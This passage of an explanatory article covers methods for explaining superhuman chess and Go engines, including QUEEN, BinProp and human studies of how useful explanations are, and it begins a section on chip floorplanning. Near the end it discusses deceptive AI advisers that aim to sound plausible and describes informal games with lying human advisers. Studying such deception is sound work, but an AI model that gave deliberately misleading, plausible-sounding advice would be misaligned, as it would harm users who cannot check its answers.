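Here $\mathbf e_s$ denotes Leela's activations for square $s$, and $W$ is a learned matrix that converts them into a form the language model can use. The weights $a_s$ add up to one and depend on what the language model has written so far. If the next word concerns a rook on h4, a well-trained block should give h4 a large weight. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the bridge adds nothing at first, and training gradually increases its effect.

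The language model must then learn to read Leela's activations. Bhaskar and colleagues kept both networks fixed and trained the bridge, along with new tokens for the squares and pieces, on questions that software could generate and answer. The questions came in four stages:

| Stage | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Current moves | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
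| Future board | After the bishop goes to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Future moves | After the pawn goes to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | 96.07% |

The later stages specify up to eight moves, and the model has to work out the resulting position. After learning to write explanations, the model solved 73.9% of a set of tactical puzzles with this training, compared with 1.3% without it. But the questions cover only where pieces are and how they can move, not why a move is good.

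GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, wrote the first explanations. It analysed 15,000 positions, and Bhaskar and colleagues removed the results that recommended illegal or poor moves, leaving about 8,600. Each explanation contains prose, a best move, a main line, a few promising moves and an evaluation.

### Merging explanations of later positions

After this stage the system wrote fluently but played badly, with a rating of 1782. Bhaskar and colleagues improved it by repeating a loop seven times:

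1. The current model explains a position and proposes three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as poor, its own best move replaces the worst.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that follow.
3. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, the loop moves to that position and starts again there, at most five times.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position, with instructions to add no chess ideas of its own.
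5. The merged explanation becomes training material only if its main line improves on the old one. Stockfish compares the two lines at the first move where they differ.

The merging follows the same rule as game search. If $v(s)$ is the value of position $s$ for the player to move, and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, then

$$v(s)=\max_a\,[-v(s_a)]$$

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Suppose that, in the three explanations, the position is worth −0.54 to the opponent after a queen move to c2, 0.00 after a pawn move to a3 and +0.32 after a pawn move to e4. The merged explanation recommends the queen move, which gives the player an advantage of 0.54, and uses the third explanation to show what is wrong with e4.

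These figures roughly match a sample of QUEEN's output. In the line it gives against e4, the players exchange pawns, a black knight jumps to g4, and the knight then captures White's bishop on f2. The text includes an alternative and its refutation, which a main line alone would omit. Training on merged explanations teaches the model to produce such comparisons in a single pass, much as AlphaZero's network learns from the results of its search.

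### How good the explanations are

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated each rating from 32 games against eight engines and placed it on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The rating fell once, from 2539 to 2434, but an estimate from 32 games can easily be off by 100 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071. Both are general-purpose models from 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

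QUEEN is still weaker than the Leela network it reads, so its explanations come from a player of grandmaster strength rather than a superhuman one.

Playing strength shows that the recommended moves are good, but not that the reasons for them are sound. Bhaskar and colleagues checked the main lines with Stockfish, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. On 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's first move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time, but only 66.6% of its main lines contained no mistakes. Gemini's figures were 89.0% and 63.0%.

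GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the explanations from 1 to 5, with Stockfish's analysis to help it:

| Model | Lines discussed | Chess ideas | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |

QUEEN did worst on chess ideas, the criterion that covers whether the text uses terms such as "fork" or "outpost" correctly and describes each move's purpose accurately. On the judge's scale, a score of 3 already means serious errors. The sample output makes such an error when it places Black's knight on f8 and calls this its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

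Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that QUEEN explains better than the leading language models do. Their results support this for moves and, more narrowly, for main lines, but contradict it for ideas, which are the reason players read explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own output, and the paper reports no ratings by human players. The loop probably contributes to the weakness on ideas, because Stockfish can reject a bad line but can't detect a false statement about an outpost, so a false idea can survive the merging and become training material.

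### Leela's reasons or a separate account

QUEEN depends heavily on Leela's activations. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced them with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the share of puzzles solved after the first training on explanations fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. This shows that the activations help the language model find good moves, but not that QUEEN's text reports what happens inside Leela.

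Bhaskar and colleagues were concerned that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and then justify it. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This is decent evidence against simple copying. It also means that QUEEN's text can't be explaining Leela's choice in the positions where the two moves differed.

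A variant of QUEEN learned first from different explanations, which software generated from templates based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. The variant reads the same Leela network and reached 2497 after three rounds of the loop. In the sample position, it also recommends moving the queen to c2, but gives partly different reasons. QUEEN's text mentions connecting the rooks, while the variant's text stresses keeping a bishop flexible and not committing a rook too early. Both sets of reasons could be true, but the difference shows that the choice of reasons depends on the training text as well as on Leela.

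QUEEN's text is best read as a separate account of the position, written with access to Leela's activations. It may sometimes match what Leela computed, but training never compares the two. The text comes before the recommended move, so it could influence the choice, but Bhaskar and colleagues report no experiment that changes the text to see whether the move changes.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap more clearly. Tang and colleagues gave a language model Stockfish's solution to each puzzle and told it to write as if it were discovering the answer. They then trained a small model called C1 on this text, and later rewarded it only for choosing the right move. C1 solved 48.1% of test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for the model that wrote its training text. Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as faithful,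 but the reasoning in the training text was made up to fit a known answer, which Stockfish had found by searching a great many positions. Solving puzzles also didn't make C1 a competent player, as it lost all 32 of its games in the QUEEN study.

### BinProp's short programs

BinProp, which Press and Golubev published in the same month as QUEEN, makes explanations easier to test by first writing each idea, called a motif, as a short program. The program takes a position and returns true or false. For example, it could check whether the player to move is ahead in material.

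A language model proposes one motif at a time for 100 steps. Software runs each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions from strong players' games, where "winning" means an advantage of 1.25 to 2.5 pawns for the player to move. The motif's usefulness is the difference between how often it holds in the two sets:

$$\Delta(f)=\Pr[f=\text{true}\mid\text{winning}]-\Pr[f=\text{true}\mid\text{losing}]$$

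The motif of being ahead in material holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif only if the difference is more than one percentage point. It also rejects near-duplicates. One model proposed a motif about having extra pieces, which held in 10,870 winning positions. The player was also ahead in material in all of them, and the new motif had a smaller difference, so BinProp rejected it.

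### A move that Anand did not play

Press and Golubev open with a position from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand. Anand, playing Black, pushed a pawn to d4, but Stockfish prefers c4. To explain this preference, BinProp searches for motifs that hold after c4 but not after d4.

Stockfish plays on from both c4 and d4 until it reaches positions with no captures or threats to resolve, and then branches into several plausible continuations. The positive boards come from c4 lines that keep Black's advantage, and the negative boards come from d4 lines. BinProp tests all its motifs on a few boards of each kind and calculates each motif's fit, which is the lower of the share of positives where it is true and the share of negatives where it is false.

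Suppose a motif about passed pawns has a Δ of 0.12 and is true on three of four positives and false on all four negatives. Its fit is 0.75, so its BinProp score, Δ × fit, is 0.09. A motif about active pieces with a Δ of 0.30 scores only 0.075 if it is true on just one of the positives. BinProp therefore ranks the passed-pawn motif first, although active pieces are the better sign of an advantage in general.

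These numbers are invented, but the published explanations do use motifs like these, including passed pawns, restricted pieces and more active pieces. A language model puts the selected motifs into words, and software checks its statements about pieces and material against the board.

### Testing motifs on nearby positions

A motif can separate the boards for an irrelevant reason. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the best move and false after the alternative, but it does little to explain why one side is better. To detect such motifs, they take a continuation that starts with the best move and replace a later move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The resulting board, a "nearby negative", looks much like a positive one and still has the pawn on d6.

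Each motif is tested on 24 boards that the language model hasn't seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. Its generalisation score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. If the pawn motif is right on all the positives and negatives but wrong on all the nearby negatives, it scores zero.

Press and Golubev tested eight language models from 2026 on 100 positions from master chess games, and repeated the test in Go with KataGo in place of Stockfish. In the direct condition, each model proposed three motifs for each position without BinProp.

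| Model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
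| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |

BinProp raised the average chess score from 7.9% to 23.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is 13.5 to 17.9 percentage points, though the interval for DeepSeek alone includes zero. Newer models are already available, so these results don't show the current limit.

The chess and Go averages are all lower than coin tossing would score. A program that tossed a coin for each board would be right about half the time in every group, but its worst group of eight would average about 35%. It would explain nothing, and real motifs fail differently. Many give the same answer on nearly every board from one game and so score zero. But a score of 29.6% doesn't mean that the explanation is right for 30% of positions.

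Other evidence suggests that the score measures something useful. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from random sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (correlation of 0.66).

They also ran the method of Kim and colleagues with Fable 5 and translated its commentary into programs. It scored 5.1%. (Written plans in the style of Cui and colleagues scored 2.4%, but their purpose is to guide a player's replies.)

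It is less clear which part of BinProp helps. In shorter runs with the same token budget, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 produced better motifs when they proposed each one independently, without feedback. Checking motifs against the boards for the move in question mattered much more. When BinProp skipped this check and ranked motifs by Δ alone, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

High-scoring motifs can also be hard to learn from. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One of these holds if there is a profitable capture, a weak pawn under pressure, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. Such a motif is closer to a small evaluation function than to a concept a player could remember. But most of Opus 5's motifs concern a single idea and its score is almost as high, so the problem is avoidable.

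### What the masters preferred

Fifteen players with master titles compared explanations that the same language model wrote with and without BinProp. They saw two positions and chose the text that better explained why one position was better for White or Black. They didn't know which method had produced each text.

| Questions | Answers | Preferred BinProp | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
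| All | 232 | 59.9% | 48.5% to 70.9% |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% | 49.6% to 82.8% |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% | 48.4% to 94.7% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the study doesn't establish that masters prefer BinProp. The intervals are wide partly because there were only 15 players, and two players who answered the same question agreed just 63% of the time. The result for the generalisation score is a little stronger. On questions with at least 75% agreement, the masters chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4% of the time (interval 51.4% to 84.0%). The masters only judged which explanation was better, so the study doesn't show whether either helped them find better moves.

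### Motifs in Go and the engine's own reasoning

In Go, BinProp raised the scores of all eight models without any tuning of its search for motifs. When asked directly, the models often proposed patterns tied to fixed points, such as three black stones in one part of the board. BinProp's motifs were more general. One estimates territory from the density of nearby stones. Another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties (the adjacent empty points that keep a group from capture). The method also helped every model in shogi, but in draughts it lowered Fable 5's score from 35.5% to 24.1%.

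Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". The language models propose motifs from their own knowledge of the game, and the engine only supplies continuations and evaluations. A motif about restricted pieces could score 100% even if nothing in Stockfish's network corresponds to it. BinProp can therefore help identify the general idea that makes a move good, but it can't show what caused the engine to choose it.

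Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to Move 37. They compared it with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, followed each for eight plies, and found three motifs that held after AlphaGo's move but not after the others. This is part of the written answer that the forum poster offered to pay for. But KataGo selected the alternatives and evaluated the moves, so the motifs describe what Move 37 achieves on the board, and AlphaGo may have chosen it for other reasons.

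## Testing whether an explanation works

Press and Golubev score BinProp's motifs by how well they separate good positions from bad ones. Other researchers ask people how convincing an explanation is, have them predict what the system will do next, or check whether the explanation helps them play better. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

In an invented position, White's king stands on g1 behind its pawns, and Black's queen and bishop both aim at the pawn on h2. The engine moves White's rook from f1 to e1 because this clears f1, which gives the king an escape square if the queen captures on h2. A language model explains that the rook takes control of the open e-file. That is true, and a coach might well say it, but it isn't why the engine chose the move.

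| What the test measures | How a researcher could run it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Close the e-file with two blocked pawns and run the engine again | The engine still plays the rook move, so the open file wasn't the reason |
| Plausibility | Ask club players how convincing the explanation is | They rate it 6 out of 7 |
| Prediction | Ask readers what the engine will play in new positions | They expect rooks on open files and predict no better than before |
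| Better decisions | Let players choose a move with the explanation in front of them | More of them find the rook move |
| Lasting learning | Give players new positions a month later, without help | They use open files more and score slightly better |

A false account of the engine's reasons can still teach a sound rule, which may be enough for a player who only wants to improve, but it is useless to someone who wants to know when to distrust the engine. Players' better decisions are also weak evidence that the explanation works, because a sentence that mentions a rook and a file almost reveals the move. Puri and colleagues' puzzle study with saliency maps has the same weakness.

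### When the judge is weaker than the system

To test people's decisions, someone must know which ones are good. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with suggestions from an AI system, and some also saw the suggested path highlighted. For the easy and medium mazes, the suggestion was wrong in 6 of 30 test questions. When the mazes were hard, the highlighting reduced overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong suggestions. People could probably check the answer because following a marked path through a hard maze takes much less effort than finding one.

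A chess player can't check an engine's main line in the same way. The line may be bad because of a reply it leaves out, and the player lacks the skill to find that reply. When a club player disagrees with a superhuman engine about a move, the player is nearly always wrong, so the player's verdict is weak evidence about both the move and the explanation.

Games offer a partial way around this problem. An engine can score the position that a person reaches after reading an explanation, so nobody has to rely on the person's opinion of the explanation. Any blind spots in the engine will affect the score, but for most chess positions the score is far more reliable than a human's judgment.

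### Playing from a description

Cui and colleagues built their test on such scores. They start with a chess puzzle of fixed length and a strategy for solving it, which specifies a move for every position that could arise. At each turn, they keep only Stockfish's best move for the solving player or its three highest-ranked replies for the opponent. In a five-ply puzzle, the pruned tree contains 25 moves. If they kept all of the opponent's replies, about 35 per turn, it would contain about 2,500.

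A language model receives this tree, the position, and instructions to write a short description that another player could follow. The description for one puzzle has Black capture a rook with the king, then lists an answer to each of White's three main replies.

A player then tries to solve the puzzle with the description in view:

1. The player makes a move.
2. Stockfish supplies up to three strong replies, and the player answers each one.
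3. Stockfish scores the resulting positions, and play continues from the one that is worst for the player.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the puzzle ends. The final position, converted into a winning chance, gives the score.

Suppose the player's three answers lead to winning chances of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30. A test that followed only the main line would record 0.85, although the opponent could have chosen the reply that leads to 0.30. Cui and colleagues illustrate the danger with a noughts-and-crosses strategy that draws when the opponent starts in the centre but loses when they start in a corner.

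Following only the worst branch also keeps the test manageable. In a five-ply puzzle with three replies to each move, the player chooses 7 moves instead of the 13 needed to explore every branch. But the test can miss worse outcomes, because a fourth reply might expose a bigger gap, or a branch that looked fine at first might turn out worse later. The score is therefore an upper limit on how well the player would do against the most damaging replies.

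### What helped the language-model players

Cui and colleagues ran the test on 100 Lichess puzzles with two OpenAI models from 2025 as players, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. In the table, o3 wrote all the descriptions. The concepts were the themes that Lichess attaches to its puzzles, such as "fork".

| Help for the player | o3's score | gpt-oss-120b's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
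| List of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description based on concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Description based on both | 0.793 | 0.509 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The concepts alone did not help o3, and adding them to the tree made the descriptions slightly worse. A player who knows that a puzzle involves a fork still has to work out which piece to move, where and when. The weaker model gained more from o3's concept descriptions, but partly because o3 had added move suggestions, some of which were wrong. In the puzzle where Black's king should take the rook, both models, given only the concepts, suggested capturing with the queen, which was illegal.

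These results show that a correct concept label can fall far short of a usable explanation, which matters for methods that rank concepts and leave the rest of the explanation to a language model. Concepts may still be useful to people, though. Cui and colleagues didn't test them on their human participants, and a strong player who hears "fork" may need nothing more.

Self-criticism improved the descriptions only when the model that wrote them was good enough to find its own mistakes. After up to three rounds, o3's score with its own tree descriptions rose from 0.813 to 0.851, as high as its score with the tree itself. The same procedure made gpt-oss-120b's descriptions worse, and o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In the king-takes-rook puzzle, gpt-oss-120b's first description correctly said that Black comes out ahead, but by the third revision it advised Black to accept that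 the game was essentially lost.

A text scores well on the test if it leads to good moves, even if it contains no reasons, so a bare list of moves and replies would do well. The test measures whether people make better decisions while the help is available, and it doesn't distinguish explanations from instructions.

### Thirty students and two kinds of description

To see whether people benefit as well, Cui and colleagues recruited 30 university students, most rated between beginner level and 2000 on Chess.com. The 30 puzzles came from a children's book of chess tactics, and the book's solutions served as the human-written descriptions. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's text and ten with o3's description of the tree. They rotated the puzzles between conditions so that no condition always got the easy ones.

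| Player and test | No description | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, up to three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Students, main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| o3, up to three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |
| o3, main line only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

The best possible score was 0.722. When students had to deal with several replies, the book's text closed about a third of the gap between their unaided score and the best possible one, and the machine's text closed about a quarter.

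On the main line alone, students scored higher with the machine-written descriptions than with the book's text. The descriptions spell out each move, so a reader can copy the moves, which is how o3 reached the optimum. When the opponent could choose other replies, the students' score fell by 0.091 with the machine's text and by 0.042 with the book's.

The tree behind the machine's text included the replies used in the test, so having too few replies can't be the whole cause. The two texts for one puzzle suggest a better explanation. The book says in one sentence that White gives up the queen on d5 and regains it with a knight fork. The machine's version goes through three replies and what to play against each, and it calls the black knight on d5 a pawn, an error that one participant noticed. After an unexpected reply, a reader who has understood the fork can look for it again instead of having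 to find the right entry in a list and trust it.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. Scores for the two kinds of text differed by 0.018 in one test and 0.031 in the other, while individual students' scores varied by about 0.12 around the average. With 30 participants, either difference could be due to chance. The benefit of having some description is much clearer.

The scores also show a problem with using language models in place of human participants. In the harder test, o3 did better with the machine's text, but the students did slightly better with the book's. A researcher who tuned descriptions on o3 might end up with texts that suit o3 rather than people. The students also had the description in front of them whenever they used it, so the study doesn't show whether they learned anything. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to solve new puzzles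 after the teaching ended.

### Removing the moves from the text

If an explanation names the move, a reader can play it without learning why it is good. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) therefore tests explanations with the move hidden. A language model chooses a move in an endgame puzzle and explains its choice. Software masks move notation and other direct hints in the explanation, and a second model uses the position and the masked text to guess the chosen move. If the remaining reasons fit that move better than others, the masked text should make the guess more accurate.

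GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations for 200 Lichess puzzles. When the same model also did the guessing, it recovered its own move in 38% to 40% of cases. That looks impressive until one asks how often it would have picked that move from the board alone, since a model is likely to repeat its own preferences. Parfenova therefore had two other models guess on 50 of the puzzles, with several controls:

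| What the guessing model saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked text improved the models' guesses so little that the gain could be due to chance. Almost all the information the guessing models got about the choice from the full explanations came from the named moves and squares.

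The percentages are low partly because the guessers were weak. With the masked text, Llama gave a readable move less than half the time, and unreadable answers counted as wrong. Masking can also remove part of a genuine reason, because many chess reasons are about particular squares. GPT-4.1-mini is a poor chess player, and only about half of its moves in these puzzles were legal. We can therefore conclude little from the experiment about the best current models, and nothing about explanations of Stockfish. But it would be useful to add its method to Cui and colleagues' test, to measure how much of a description's benefit remains without the moves.

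Parfenova also found that irrelevant explanations made another model, Qwen2.5-32B, worse at finding the correct move. The model ranked every legal move in each position. In the puzzles used to test brief explanations, it put the correct move in its top three 42% of the time when given only the board, but 26% of the time after reading a fluent explanation from a different puzzle.

Familiar chess language was a poor guide to whether a move was correct. In pawn endings, the model's move was much easier to guess when the explanation mentioned a typical idea, such as promotion or king activity (55% success, compared with 26% for other explanations). But the move was correct only slightly more often, in 14% of cases compared with 11%. In rook endings, the move was correct less often when the explanation mentioned a typical idea, in 9% of cases compared with 14%.

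### Satisfaction and learning

People's ratings can be just as uninformative. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers about forks and pins in chess with up to ten practice puzzles. The workers then attempted five test puzzles without help. When they made a mistake during practice, one group saw only the recommended move. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group got a useful explanation instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

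| Explanation during practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The score for a puzzle is $1/\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}$. Someone who solves a two-move puzzle without mistakes in 30 seconds gets 0.129, and someone who needs 48 seconds gets 0.102.

People who had received useful explanations did significantly better on the test than those who had received empty ones. But the three groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of how satisfied they were or how well the system explained things, so the questionnaire alone wouldn't have revealed the difference in learning.

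The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Useful explanations did not lead to significantly better results than no explanations. People wrote the explanations, so the experiment did not test an automatic method. The researchers also discarded 44% of the test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, but they discarded nearly the same share in every group, which makes it less likely that the filtering produced the difference.

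Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether people learn from explanations generated by software. Their program finds the terms in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation that contribute most to a move and turns them into a sentence. In a study of chess endgames over several days, they measured how well people played after the explanations were removed. People significantly outperformed both comparison groups when their explanations also included knowledge that human experts had added from outside Stockfish's evaluation, such as whether a move leads to checkmate.

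### Faithful explanations that people can't use

Faithfulness is an appealing thing to optimise because researchers can measure it without recruiting anyone. For pictures, a common automatic score measures how far the system's confidence in its answer falls when the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest are deleted. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such scores identify the maps that help people.

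They asked 1,150 participants to learn how an image classifier behaves. Participants studied example pictures with the classifier's answers, either with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for new pictures, where no maps were available. The usefulness of a method is

$$\text{Utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

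so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The full measure combines the results of three training sessions.

| Task | Best utility among six methods | Utility of an uninformative map |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out that a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the background | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Learning how a classifier distinguishes two families of leaves | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Understanding a classifier's errors with two species of fox | 1.00 | 0.94 |

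The automatic faithfulness score predicted these results poorly. If anything, the methods with higher scores were less useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of the image the classifier uses, but not what it detects there. For example, knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if both animals have similar ears.

Faithfulness still matters. The study covered six methods and one type of faithfulness score, and Huber and colleagues found with Atari agents that such scores depend on how the software deletes the pixels. But even a perfectly faithful map must contain something a person can use. The complete list of a network's parameters is as faithful as an explanation can be, but nobody could predict a move from it.

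### How much an explanation could be worth

A small improvement in people's decisions is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define three quantities that put it on a scale:

$$\Delta_{\text{theory}}=R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad \Delta_{\text{compl}}=R_X-R_H,\qquad \Delta_{\text{behaviour}}=B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}$$

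Here $R_X$ is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the relevant information in the case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the best score someone could get knowing only the overall odds. $R_H$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the choices people made without the explanation. The two $B$ terms are the scores of real people with and without the explanation.

Suppose a fast but fallible engine suggests a sacrifice in 100 positions, and a deeper search later shows that 60 of the sacrifices are sound. Playing a sound sacrifice wins and scores 1, playing an unsound one loses and scores 0, and declining the suggestion draws and scores 0.5.

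| Player | Sound ones accepted, of 60 | Unsound ones accepted, of 40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 0.600 |
| No explanation | 45 | 20 | 0.625 |
| Persuasive explanation | 54 | 24 | 0.650 |
| Explanation that includes refutations | 54 | 8 | 0.730 |
| Ideal player | 60 | 0 | 0.800 |

Someone who knows only the odds does best by accepting everything, which scores 0.600, so the theoretical value is 0.800 − 0.600, or 0.200. The players' unaided choices already contain some information, and an ideal decision-maker who saw only those choices would follow them and score 0.625. That leaves a complementary value of 0.175. The persuasive explanation achieves 0.025 of this, or about 14%, and the explanation with refutations achieves 0.105, or 60%.

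Players do better with the persuasive text than with no explanation because they accept nine more sound sacrifices and only four more unsound ones. If they had accepted ten more unsound ones instead of four, they would have done worse than with no explanation.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the case and the system's output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. For example, a chess position determines whether a sacrifice is sound, so a perfect reasoner wouldn't need an explanation. Such explanations have value only because people can't work out everything the position implies. Explanations of a superhuman system's decisions could therefore help a lot, but people may still be unable to understand a particular one.

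Measuring the three quantities also requires a record of which decisions were right. In chess, a deeper search can usually provide one. In other fields, researchers may have to wait for a real outcome or run a slow simulation.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI system had raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words had raised it by 7. Without that comparison, researchers could easily have credited most of the improvement to the content of the explanation. In a second study, on whether product reviews were positive, people gained almost nothing from explanations. This was predictable because the explanations contained little information that wasn't already in people's own judgements. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted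 decisions, which found no significant improvement from adding explanations.

### Convincing people of right and wrong answers

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that researchers should stop selecting explanation methods for plausibility, and the persuasive text in the sacrifice example shows why. They define plausibility as the similarity between a machine's explanation and the one a person would give. It was the most common criterion in a review they cite, used in 62 of the 181 papers that measured their explanations.

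They object that this similarity has no necessary connection with whether the system is right. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a more plausible explanation makes doctors accept another 5% of its outputs. If the explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong outputs, a tenth of those extra outputs are wrong, or 0.5% of all cases.

The same assumption also rules out complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone. If a person accepts a share $f$ of the outputs regardless of whether they are right, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, the team's accuracy is $fm+(1-f)h$, where $m$ is the system's accuracy and $h$ the person's. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the better of the two. When the system is the stronger member, Jin and colleagues show that the team beats it only if

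$$f_r>\frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,f_w+\frac{m-h}{m(1-h)}$$

where $f_r$ is the share of right outputs that the person accepts and $f_w$ the share of wrong ones. For a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 90% of the time, $f_r$ has to exceed 83% even if the person catches every error. If the system is right 99% of the time, the figure is 98.5%. With a superhuman system, a reader who spots every mistake can thus still lower the overall result by rejecting a few good answers.

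Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as an intermediate measure. If explanations of wrong outputs reliably look less plausible than explanations of right ones, people can use the difference to spot errors. But human reasoning is an especially poor standard for judging a system that detects more than people do. The commentators who first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake might have found an accurate explanation of it implausible.

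A deliberately misleading adviser would also try to sound plausible. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes using chess to study AI advisers that may be deceptive, and points out that a deceptive one needs to understand both people and chess. Whether a bad move looks good depends on how humans see the board, which an engine like Stockfish doesn't model.

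There is little good evidence on whether weaker players can detect such advice. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2024) studied honest advice of varying quality. Tournament players evaluated positions and could revise their answers after hearing from a stronger or weaker player. They ignored too much of the advice, and the weaker participants lost more by keeping their first answer. People can therefore rely too little on advice as well as too much, and a warning about deceptive advisers could make them rely on it even less.

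Volunteers have tested the deceptive case in two informal games. In each, a player faced a chess computer with advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The first player, who was very roughly 700 rating points weaker than the advisers, won but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The second player, who was new to chess, lost. Short of time, this player followed a liar's advice to capture in the corner and lost the queen, although the honest adviser had called the capture a terrible blunder. Yet after the game, the player was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture had lied and, on learning that there were two liars, correctly named the other.

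## How learned chip floorplanning works and how it compares with experts

Engineers who arrange the parts of a computer chip may wait up to three days to learn how good one arrangement is, whereas a chess engine can evaluate a move in seconds. An AI system learning to arrange chip parts therefore has to train on a quick estimate of quality. Much of the argument over whether Google's system beats human experts is about how well that estimate predicts the quality of the finished chip.

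### From a list of connections to a layout

A modern chip has dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing unit. For each block, engineers start from a netlist, which lists its components and their connections. Millions are standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Up to a few hundred are macros, mostly memories, which take up far more room. Floorplanning means deciding where the macros go. The aim is to keep power, delay and area low without packing components or wires too tightly, as Google Research explains in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

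Long wires use more power and slow signals down, so a memory should be placed near the logic that reads it. But if every macro moves towards the middle, too many wires have to pass through the same space, and this congestion forces some of them to take detours.

The layout also has to meet timing limits. A chip's clock ticks at fixed intervals, and every signal must reach its destination before the next tick. Slack is the time a signal has to spare. If the interval is 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and a signal needs 1,150, its slack is −150 picoseconds. The worst negative slack is the slack of the slowest path, and the total negative slack is the sum for all late paths.

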